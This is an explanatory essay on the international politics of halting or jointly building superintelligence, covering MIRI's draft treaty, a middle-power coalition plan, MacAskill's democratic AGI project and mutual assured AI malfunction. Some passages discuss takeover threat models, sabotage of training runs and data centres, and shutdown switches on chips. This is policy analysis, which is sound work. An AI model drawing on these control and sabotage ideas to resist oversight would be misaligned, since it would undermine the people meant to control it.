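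### Washington and Beijing talk directly

While these bodies were gathering signatures, the United States and China began dealing with each other on AI. On 26 September 2026 they announced an official dialogue, and the American side also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control.

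The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Such an agreement would be broader than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained what "involved" means or how the other could check compliance.

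WAICO can't have started this process, because the two governments were already preparing for their first official AI talks under Trump when its founders signed in July, as The Next Web reported at the time. Pax Silica was seven months old by then, so it could have played some part. More likely, the process began because each government could already hurt the other directly. They had been bargaining over chips and minerals since their 2025 truce, and both had reason to fear an AI accident or a misunderstanding between their armed forces.

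Direct talks include both major powers but leave every other country with little influence over the terms. Kazakhstan, for example, can belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica but is not part of the dialogue between the United States and China.

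## Could an agreement to halt superintelligence begin without the United States or China?

The United States and China could keep talking for years while their companies build more capable models. Two groups of researchers have drafted agreements to stop this work before it produces superintelligence, but they disagree about who must sign first. One group proposes that middle powers start alone and put pressure on both governments. The other, MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes that the United States and China found and run the agreement together.

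### Starting with the middle powers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that a middle power has little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and cannot, on its own, make either major power stop. It may therefore side with one major power and hope that power wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The same researchers have since drafted an agreement that would give middle powers another option.

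The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. It could therefore start without the United States, unlike Einstein's partial world government, which needed two-thirds of the world's industry. Before it took effect, governments could show they were willing to take part without provoking Washington or Beijing and without paying for sanctions too weak to matter.

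Members would accept checks on their own AI work and could copy those checks from MIRI's plan. They would also control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. An American or Chinese developer could then lose suppliers and customers in member countries.

The penalties would rise as an outsider's research became more dangerous. Members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut off the outsider's economy completely. The agreement would list each red line and the response to it in advance, so outsiders would know what to expect. All members would respond together, which the drafters hope would spread any retaliation across all of them.

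In the most extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in the usual sense, so many governments would probably reject the claim.

The drafters think AI justifies such measures because it may not lead to a balance like the nuclear one, in which each side can destroy the other. They argue that if a country automated every important step of AI research, it could keep extending its lead until it was strong enough to overpower all its rivals.

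The drafters also expect the coalition to become harder to resist as it grows, until one major power sees that it could use membership against the other. Suppose members produce a third of the world's output. If China joined, that share would rise to about half, and the United States would face an embargo from its main rival as well as its allies. If the United States joined first, China would face an embargo from nearly every supplier of advanced chips. Each would have reason to fear being the last one outside, and the drafters think both might then stop racing.

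This argument works better for a country that thinks it is losing. China has far less computing power than the United States, so it would give up less by stopping. But if the Americans carried on despite the embargo, China would have stopped for nothing. American leaders might also see a coalition that included China but not the United States as a Chinese bloc, whatever its rules, and become less willing to join.

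### Which countries could reach 20%?

World output was roughly $117 trillion in 2025, and the world's population was about 8.2 billion. The signatories would therefore need about $23 trillion in combined output and 1.6 billion people. The shares below are rounded estimates for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Group | World GDP | World population | Enough? | Main chokepoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
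| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% | No | EUV machines, Japanese chipmaking tools, most high-bandwidth memory |
| The same group with India | 34% | 27% | Yes | The same |
| The same group with Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan instead of India | 34% | 21% | Yes, narrowly | The same |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes, narrowly | EUV machines |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh | 8% | 32% | No | None |

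Rich democracies could easily meet the GDP condition, but they have too few people. India alone would make up the shortfall. Without India, they would need four of the world's other most populous countries to join.

India has usually avoided choices of this kind. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how India, South Korea and Singapore delay commitments, align with a major power only on some issues, and act as go-betweens on norms. A country that benefits from dealing with both the United States and China has little reason to help found a coalition that might have to embargo them.

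None of these groups includes Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, but MIRI's team suggests that it could follow an AI agreement without signing it, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. That approach might work for an AI agreement that the United States backed, but Taiwan depends on American weapons and could hardly risk joining an embargo against the United States.

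The threshold is also based on economic size and population, although the coalition's power would come largely from controlling chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The EU and India could bring the agreement into force without South Korea, which makes memory chips, or Japan, which makes chipmaking tools. The drafters could require certain suppliers to join first, but each would then have a veto, like the 44 states named in the nuclear test ban treaty, and the United States would know which governments to press.

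### MIRI's agreement between the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text of MIRI's plan. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decided by consensus. A technical body under the council would set the detailed rules and coordinate inspections.

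MIRI wants as many countries as possible to join, but countries outside the council would have little influence. They could recommend amendments, which the council could ignore. The council's own amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed, so the United States and China could change the rules for everyone else.

The limits on training use floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs:

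| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers submit code and data, use only approved methods, and need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations in training. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

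Within 120 days, members would have to bring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors would monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be too slow for a banned training run.

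Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and owners would have to switch off any chips inspectors could not verify. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of equipment for making AI chips would need the council's consensus, because a country might otherwise join, build a chip industry and then leave. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or this equipment to non-members.

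The consensus rule creates a gap in enforcement. Members could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. Baruch had wanted to abolish a similar veto over penalties for atomic violations. MIRI's draft partly makes up for the gap by letting the United States and China each run their own checks, using their own satellites and spies and everything the technical body learns. Blocking an inspection would also make the other country suspicious, but the agreement would then depend on what that country was willing to do about it.

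A member could leave with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. In that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face force if it tried to build superintelligence. A small country might have to accept these terms, but it's hard to imagine the United States surrendering its data centres because a treaty required it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention a stronger option, a set of switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

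### Why would the two rivals agree?

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) answers this mainly with examples of enemies who joined forces against a greater threat, citing the wartime alliance between Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, and the truce between China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan. MIRI finds it plausible that either Washington or Beijing becomes fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

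The comparison to wartime alliances is weaker than it looks, because an enemy army had already attacked at least one of the partners in each case. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is not an external threat of that kind and that its danger may not seem clear. Companies in the United States and China also expect to profit from building it, whereas few people in Britain or the Soviet Union expected to profit from Nazi Germany.

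Others have suggested gentler or more gradual routes. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a July plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would stretch development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* offers a plan that could begin without China. It calls on the United States to ban superintelligence at home, then build an international agreement whose members would deter outsiders with export controls and sanctions.

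Scher and colleagues think an American pause on its own might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The late-2026 estimates of China's lag are similar or shorter, so a unilateral ban would very quickly have to win China's agreement or cut off its computing power.

### What if smaller countries stay outside?

MIRI argues that its agreement could work if only some countries joined, but it assumes that the United States and China would be among them. If those two stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

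The controls on the chip supply are meant to prevent that. In MIRI's view, a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would make it almost impossible for anyone else to produce the best AI hardware. Outsiders could rent chips in member countries, but only under monitoring, and the chips they already owned would gradually wear out.

Joining would let a country keep and buy AI chips under supervision, along with the shared computing and technical help that MIRI proposes for newcomers. Outsiders would face bans on their AI services and on chip sales, followed by sanctions and visa bans if they worked towards superintelligence. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. A member that did so would have to explain its targets and say what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but the country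 under attack would have made no such promise.

MIRI concedes that countries outside the agreement could cause serious trouble even with few chips, for example because they might attract AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so even a few could make a difference to a small programme abroad. Under the agreement, people from member countries could not help with banned research anywhere, and those who moved abroad to do so would risk arrest. The agreement would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer work.

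Members could still hide laboratories in countries outside the agreement, where companies would have lower costs because they had fewer rules to follow. These companies might undercut rivals in member countries, and the rivals would then lobby their own governments to stay out or leave. The ban on outsiders' AI services should reduce that advantage. Monitoring outsiders would also cost money, especially in the early years, when there would be more of them to watch and fewer members to share the work.

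Better algorithms could eventually make the hardware limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, or to 1/81 after four years. A job that takes 16 H100s two years today would then take them about nine days. A single discovery can also bring years' worth of reductions at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation to about a seventh.

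MIRI therefore wants to ban research on more capable AI methods as well as large training runs. It thinks a country with few chips would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage, and progress would presumably slow if most researchers stopped. But a few people testing ideas on ordinary computers are much harder to detect than a large data centre. This is the weakest part of MIRI's case for partial adoption, and it gets weaker the longer the halt lasts.

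### Could middle powers withstand retaliation?

A coalition without the United States would be vulnerable to American pressure on one member at a time. Washington could, for example, offer South Korea better trade terms or threaten to withdraw American troops. The middle-power drafters accept this objection and say they did not have time to deal with it in their first version. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, but these might not outweigh what Washington could offer or threaten.

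They also reply that members' leaders would have to believe deeply in the danger. If a government thinks that even a successful American superintelligence would leave its country powerless, it has little to gain from a deal with Washington. That may be true, but the agreement would then need some 20 or 30 governments to keep believing this through elections and recessions.

In early 2026 President Trump threatened higher tariffs on the Netherlands and other countries that opposed his plan to annex Greenland, then backed down. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* takes this as a sign of the limits of coercion, even against close allies. But those governments were defending an ally's territory, which voters understand more easily than a ban on training runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key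 win* (2026), the Dutch government has joined Pax Silica while still objecting to the MATCH Act. It is willing to resist Washington on some points, but joining an embargo on the United States would be a much larger step.

Even if members acted together, they might not share the cost of retaliation, because the United States or China could choose which of them to hit. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, so it would suffer far more than India from American retaliation. China could withhold rare earths from whichever member needed them most. The members would probably need a fund to compensate the worst affected, with the richest countries paying most of it.

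The Netherlands would have a particular problem because ASML's machines contain American parts. GZERO Media (2023) wrote that Washington could stop ASML from building them by denying it key components. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. Under the MATCH Act, companies that defied the American rules could also lose software and customers. If the Dutch cut off the United States and the Americans cut off ASML, neither side could make new EUV machines, and American chipmakers would suffer too.

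The United States could wait longer in such a standoff because it already has most of the world's AI computing capacity, roughly 75% according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If American capacity would normally double in a year, an embargo that stopped all new chips would leave the country with half the capacity it had planned for the end of that year, but still as much as it has today. A middle-power embargo would not stop all new chips, since TSMC could keep making them with machines it already owns, and the American company Micron could supply some of the memory.

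The embargo might therefore take years to do much damage, and by then both major powers might have replacements. ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had built a prototype EUV machine, though it was not yet ready for commercial use. The middle-power drafters themselves expected the major powers to develop domestic supply chains within a few years.

### A major power close to its goal

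Sanctions would be least effective when the danger was greatest. If American leaders expected to build superintelligence in three years, an embargo that cost a tenth of the country's output each year would cost about 30% of one year's output in total. Leaders who thought the winner would dominate the world economy would gladly pay that. MIRI notes that the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of annual GDP at its peak, to show how much governments will spend to defeat a threat, but they might spend as much to win a race.

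The drafters agree that economic isolation might fail at this stage, which is why they included a right of self-defence. They expect members would have to impose at least some of the threatened penalties. They hope that, if time were short, harsh sanctions could slow the major powers' programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent.

That deterrent is hard to make credible. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but using them would invite devastating retaliation. The same researchers had earlier called nuclear threats an unreliable way to stop AI research, because nobody could say exactly when a project had crossed the line, and the response could not start small. Threatening cyberattacks on data centres would be more believable, but the United States and China could retaliate in kind.

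A middle-power agreement would therefore have its best chance while leaders in Washington and Beijing still doubted that superintelligence was near. It might make racing less attractive and give sceptics in both countries an argument for stopping, but by itself it probably couldn't stop either one.

### Bargaining for a share instead

Many researchers advise middle powers to use their leverage to get better terms from a major power. In its newsletter, Forethought predicts that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and that the United States might then produce up to 99% of world GDP. But it also thinks that China could win, and that the United States therefore needs help from Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Forethought advises them to give that help and bargain for something in return.

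The United Arab Emirates has already made a deal of this kind. According to Chatham House, it stopped seeking full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI, and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, a huge American data-centre project. Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The Emirates could negotiate good terms because it had money and energy to offer, and countries with less to offer may do worse.

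The middle-power drafters would call relying on a patron "Vassal's Wager". For the bet to succeed, the patron has to win the race, keep control of what it builds, avoid a catastrophic war with its rival and then respect the country's independence. If each of these had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 24% (0.7⁴).

A promise is also worth little to a country that cannot enforce it. The United States now needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, but a country with superintelligence might soon need nothing from the Netherlands, which would then have little leverage to enforce a promise. Middle powers that bargain should therefore prefer benefits they can keep, such as data centres on their own soil, to promises about a world after superintelligence.

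The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* warns that a special relationship can become a means of coercion. It says even Britain's began to erode when the United States used its technological dominance to demand concessions on trade and regulation. The council wants the EU to start a club of middle powers that would share the cost of developing its own AI. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", meaning that a country has enough control over AI to develop and use it in line with its own interests.

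Brookings takes a position between these. It wants middle powers to be able to switch suppliers and keep some capacity of their own, without giving up useful partnerships. It sees their best opportunity in robots and industrial AI, where they can build on their manufacturing.

None of this would stop a race, and building another set of advanced models could even add a competitor. But a country could also bargain for safety. For example, South Korea might supply memory chips only to companies that let outside inspectors test their models. It would be asking for much less than a halt, so Washington would have less reason to retaliate.

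### What governments have done so far

No government appears to have adopted either draft by early December 2026. The closest thing to a middle-power initiative is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched at the United Nations on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it.

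The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passed certain levels of capability. That institution could one day resemble the technical body in MIRI's plan. But the statement doesn't propose a slowdown, as The Straits Times noted in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, and it contains no penalties. It is also not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

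The 20 countries have about 15% of world GDP and 6% of its population, so they would miss both parts of the middle-power threshold. If the Commission's signature brought in the whole EU, the shares would rise to about 25% and 9%. The group would then need nearly 900 million more people to meet the population part, and India has not signed. Japan and South Korea have not signed either, though the Netherlands has.

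A day after the launch, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, wants each country to immediately start licensing AI companies and barring from its market any that fail basic safety requirements. This resembles the import restrictions in the middle-power plan, but a country could begin without waiting for others. The EU would have the most influence because its market is so large.

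Others doubt that middle powers can do much. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argued in November that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

The talks between Washington and Beijing look a little more like the start of MIRI's plan. MIRI's *Summary* describes a possible path that begins with joint promises about the use of AI, followed by secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would test ways to verify limits and negotiate the agreement itself only after those steps. They have announced a channel for AI incidents, but The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that they haven't agreed on what counts as an incident, so neither side knows when it would have to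 use the channel. Neither government has offered to limit its own training runs.

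## Could a US-led group build advanced AI without China?

Middle powers could also use their hold over chip supplies to demand a place in an American-led project that would build superintelligence rather than prevent it. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan of this kind. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, wants a few democracies to jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States founded with its allies in 1964.

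### Nine founders and one majority owner

In MacAskill's proposal, the founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. He leaves out China because he assumes Washington would refuse to have it as a founder. He also leaves out Taiwan, even though TSMC is based there, to make it easier for China to join later.

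Governments would invest in the project and vote in proportion to their shares.

| Shareholder | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries that respect the project's limits | 10% | None for non-members |
| Later investors | 23% | Governments only |

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what principles it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

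Members would stop training the most capable models outside the project. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), another version of the same text, sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the level at which MIRI's agreement would ban training. A member could exceed the limit only with the project's permission and under oversight to check that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.

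A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it stayed below the limit and did not attack members. It could then buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. They would cut off AI-related trade with all other non-members.

### Why start with a few democracies?

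MacAskill expects a small group to agree faster than a large one, and a group of democracies to make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments than a UN project would. He concedes that the group would leave out most of the world's people, and that excluding China could lead to an AI race or to conflict.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that if AI improved quickly enough after the first AGI, the project that built it might be able to disarm every other country and become a world government in practice. They want several democracies in charge so that no single leader could take that power. In their simple model, each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If four leaders had to agree, the chance that all of them would want to is 0.16% (0.2⁴).

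That calculation assumes that the leaders' ambitions are unrelated and that each leader can stop the others. But authoritarian movements often grow in several countries at once, and a partner with less than 2% of the votes could not stop much by itself.

Other governments, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, could later buy into the remaining 23% if they accepted the rules. Members could turn away a willing applicant only through a major decision, so the project would be closer to an open coalition than NATO is. MacAskill wants to encourage China to join. But if China bought all 23%, it would not count as a founder and would have about a quarter of the votes, too few to block a major decision. The Soviet Union had similar reasons to distrust a world government in which it would always be outvoted.

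### Why would Washington share control?

The partners could help pay. MacAskill thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and that the eight smaller founders would contribute about $150 billion of that. But five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 without such partners.

Help with getting chips and researchers may be worth more to Washington. The partners could guarantee that the project got the first chips from each factory, and help persuade ASML and TSMC to expand. Foreign researchers might be more willing to work on AGI if their own governments had a say, and an international project might also attract Americans who would refuse to join a purely national one.

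MacAskill also says the partners could threaten to withhold lithography machines, sell to China instead, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project on the model of Airbus, which European countries created to compete with Boeing. He thinks they should form a bloc before approaching Washington, to strengthen their position. He admits that governments would not come close to making such threats today, but thinks leaders might if they believed superintelligence was close. He thinks even weak threats might be enough, since the United States would keep control of most decisions.

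According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the United States committed to an international satellite system before its allies had put much pressure on it, because it wanted to impress developing countries during the Cold War. The Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, has shown little interest in winning goodwill that way. The United States depends more on allies for AI chips than it did for satellites, which should give them more leverage, but American export rules also apply to most of those suppliers.

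MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote about it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve gradually and that companies will solve the problem of controlling it for commercial reasons.

### Earlier plans for a democratic coalition

An older plan would have democracies regulate AI together and leave companies to build it. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposed that members commit to regulating their own developers against catastrophic risks, sharing the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping outsiders from undercutting the group, mainly through controls on chips and cloud computing. He thought the group might at first look like a new CoCom, though with rules to restrain its most powerful members.

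Under O'Keefe's plan, most states willing to accept the package could join. He left open whether that should include China, which had shown some interest in preventing an AI catastrophe. He noted that a country given chips or models in return for its support could take them and then leave. He also thought his plan would work best if private companies did most of the development, since governments would find it harder to regulate their own projects. MacAskill's plan would create such a government project, and its largest owner would also be its most important regulator.

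Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put more weight on winning in an October 2024 essay. He described an "entente" in which democracies would gain a lead by "scaling quickly" and denying chips to their adversaries. They would use AI for military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that supported them. As the group grew, its isolated adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. Streit also expected a democratic nucleus to draw in outsiders by offering a better life, but he wanted it to trade with everyone and partly disarm.

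Amodei has since added limits. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argued in January 2026 that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and ruled out mass surveillance and propaganda against their own people. That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for compulsory outside testing of powerful models and for government power to block their release.

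In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Alberto summarises Amodei's plan in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as three stages: independent evaluators inside companies, then coordination among laboratories in democracies, then an international arrangement that includes China. Amodei has dropped his call to scale quickly, but he still wants democracies to organise first and approach China afterwards.

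### Selling shares to everyone

Instead of founding a new body, the philosopher Nick Bostrom would let people, pension funds and governments all over the world buy shares in one or more AI companies (Bostrom 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*). The host country, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies but would keep its power to regulate them. Even the host's rivals could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The companies could put some data centres abroad to make a seizure harder.

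This model could begin without a treaty because it relies on existing company law and property rights. Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than a project owned by the US government, which would give 95.8% of the world's people no stake. He does not expect share ownership to make China give up its own AI projects, though it might make them a little smaller or less urgent. He put the model forward for comparison and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction.

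Its main weakness is that shares can bring profit without control. Anyone can buy stock in Alphabet or Meta, but their founders hold most of the votes. The American government could also forbid a company from selling its best models to countries that had invested in it. A Chinese fund might then own a fifth of the company that gave the United States a military advantage over China. Washington would also have to welcome Chinese investment while restricting China's access to chips, which seems unlikely.

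### Would China sabotage the project?

A project that excludes China might not last long enough to offer China anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state will try to stop a rival from monopolising advanced AI before the rival succeeds. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else.

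Rival states could begin by spying on the project. Insiders or hackers could then tamper with training so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the centre itself. Burying the computers would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

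Hendrycks and colleagues expect these threats to produce a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. No state would try for a monopoly, because each would expect its rivals to wreck the attempt. They mostly criticize a proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, but a project in which the United States held 52% might look much the same to Beijing. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the paper, had taken out a newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Hendrycks and colleagues still want the United States to compete, as long as it does not seek complete dominance.

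History only partly supports the prediction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of German nuclear work during the Second World War. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and neither Iran nor North Korea could retaliate on anything near the scale the United States could. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

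The standoff could also break down, because it requires each side to see what the other is building and be able to disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could eventually make covert sabotage impossible. A state that wanted to stop a rival would then have only missiles left, and a threat to use them would be far more likely to start a war.

MacAskill's design has mixed effects on this danger. With data centres in several countries, no single attack would stop the project, and an attack on one founder would anger the other eight. But he would also give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the data centres down. If any one of them could use a switch alone, a hacker could shut down the data centres by breaking into the least secure of the nine governments.

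### What else China might do

China would have safer responses than sabotage. It could restrict rare earth exports, a tactic that helped it get some American controls suspended in 2025, or try to steal the project's models. It could also keep giving its own models away, which would leave poor countries little reason to accept the project's limits in return for restricted access to American models.

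Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests that it would receive such a project badly. According to Alberto, President Xi Jinping called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook". The state newspaper Global Times wrote that the slowdown was meant to hold back China's AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Amodei had proposed including China in the last stage, so a plan to cut China off from AI trade if it kept training large models would presumably be received even worse.

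The official reaction may be partly tactical, since a government can denounce a plan in public and still negotiate. Amodei's wording may also have contributed. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci argued that Amodei could hardly expect China to negotiate after describing it as a "grave danger". Falcucci suggested starting from what both sides stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their arms talks.

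MacAskill proposes to make staying peaceful worthwhile by setting aside 10% of the shares for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so if every country qualified, it would receive roughly 0.9% of the shares. In return, it would have to give up frontier training while a group led by its main rival continued. China could buy more shares by joining, but the free shares are very little compensation for such a large concession.

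The promise to respect China's sovereignty could matter more than the money, if China believed it. MacAskill and Hadshar want these reassurances to be credible, but they don't explain how an outsider could enforce them against a project with superintelligence. Chinese inspectors or a Chinese veto over military uses would be more convincing, but Washington would be much less willing to accept either than to hand over a few shares.

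### A race with no winner

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who studies AI safety, rejected the idea that a lead would help. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) replied to Amodei's proposal for an entente by calling the contest a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race gains an advantage over the other side, but Tegmark thought developers would build AGI before they knew how to control it, so both sides would lose as soon as either one finished. He also thought a Western attempt to win would push China to race and lead both sides to neglect safety.

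He wanted the United States and China each to set national safety standards that allowed useful, controllable AI and kept AGI off the market until its makers could prove it safe. Each country would do this in its own interest, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. The two could later align their standards and press other countries to adopt them. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of such voluntary restraint, because armed forces want the abilities that the standards would forbid.

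The dispute depends mainly on how soon people can learn to control AGI. If nobody can do it in time, it makes no difference who leads. But if a few more months or years of work would be enough, a developer with a long lead could pause to do that work without being overtaken. MacAskill relies on this possibility. He accepts that a huge joint project would bring AGI sooner, but thinks being able to pause near the end, with capable AI systems helping on safety research, would be worth more than the time lost at the start.

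Larger training runs could extend the American lead of roughly three to seven months. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, then runs three times larger would add about five months and runs ten times larger about eleven. That would be enough for a real pause, but only if the project stopped China from copying or stealing its models and China did not expand its own effort in response.

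It would also be hard to hold China to the limit. About 63,000 H100 chips running at half their top speed could perform 10²⁷ operations in six months. The institute estimates that China already has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, so China could exceed the limit with less than 2% of them. A ban on chip sales could keep China behind the project, but China would stay below the limit only if it agreed to.

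A lead in AI models may not give a US-led group a lead in power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI becomes military domination when factories, energy, minerals and skilled workers also count. If the advantage is modest, China has less reason to attack the group's project, but the group also has less power to make China accept its terms.

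The United States may not want to use a lead to slow down. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Under MacAskill's rules, Washington could decide most questions about the pace of development alone. Its partners would have a say only over major decisions such as releasing a model.

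### Can the partners bind a majority owner?

Even the two-thirds rule offers limited protection. Only the founders would own voting shares when the project begins, so the American 52% would be 78% of the votes cast (52 out of 67). It would stay that high if companies, which cannot vote, bought all the remaining shares. The stronger restraint is the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes this requirement, but Forethought's draft treaty mentions only two-thirds of the votes. If governments adopted that text unchanged, the United States could at first make every decision alone, including amending the treaty.

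As a physical safeguard, MacAskill proposes putting half the computing power outside the United States. The founders would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and divide the key so that six founders would have to agree to unlock them. This would protect a stored model, but its operators normally have to unlock the weights to run it. The United States could take over the data centres on its territory while a model was running there. It would also have most of the engineers who knew how to build another.

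The shutdown switches are meant to deter such a takeover, but MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept them. He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The United States would then keep at least the chips it owned, on top of the large private supply it already has.

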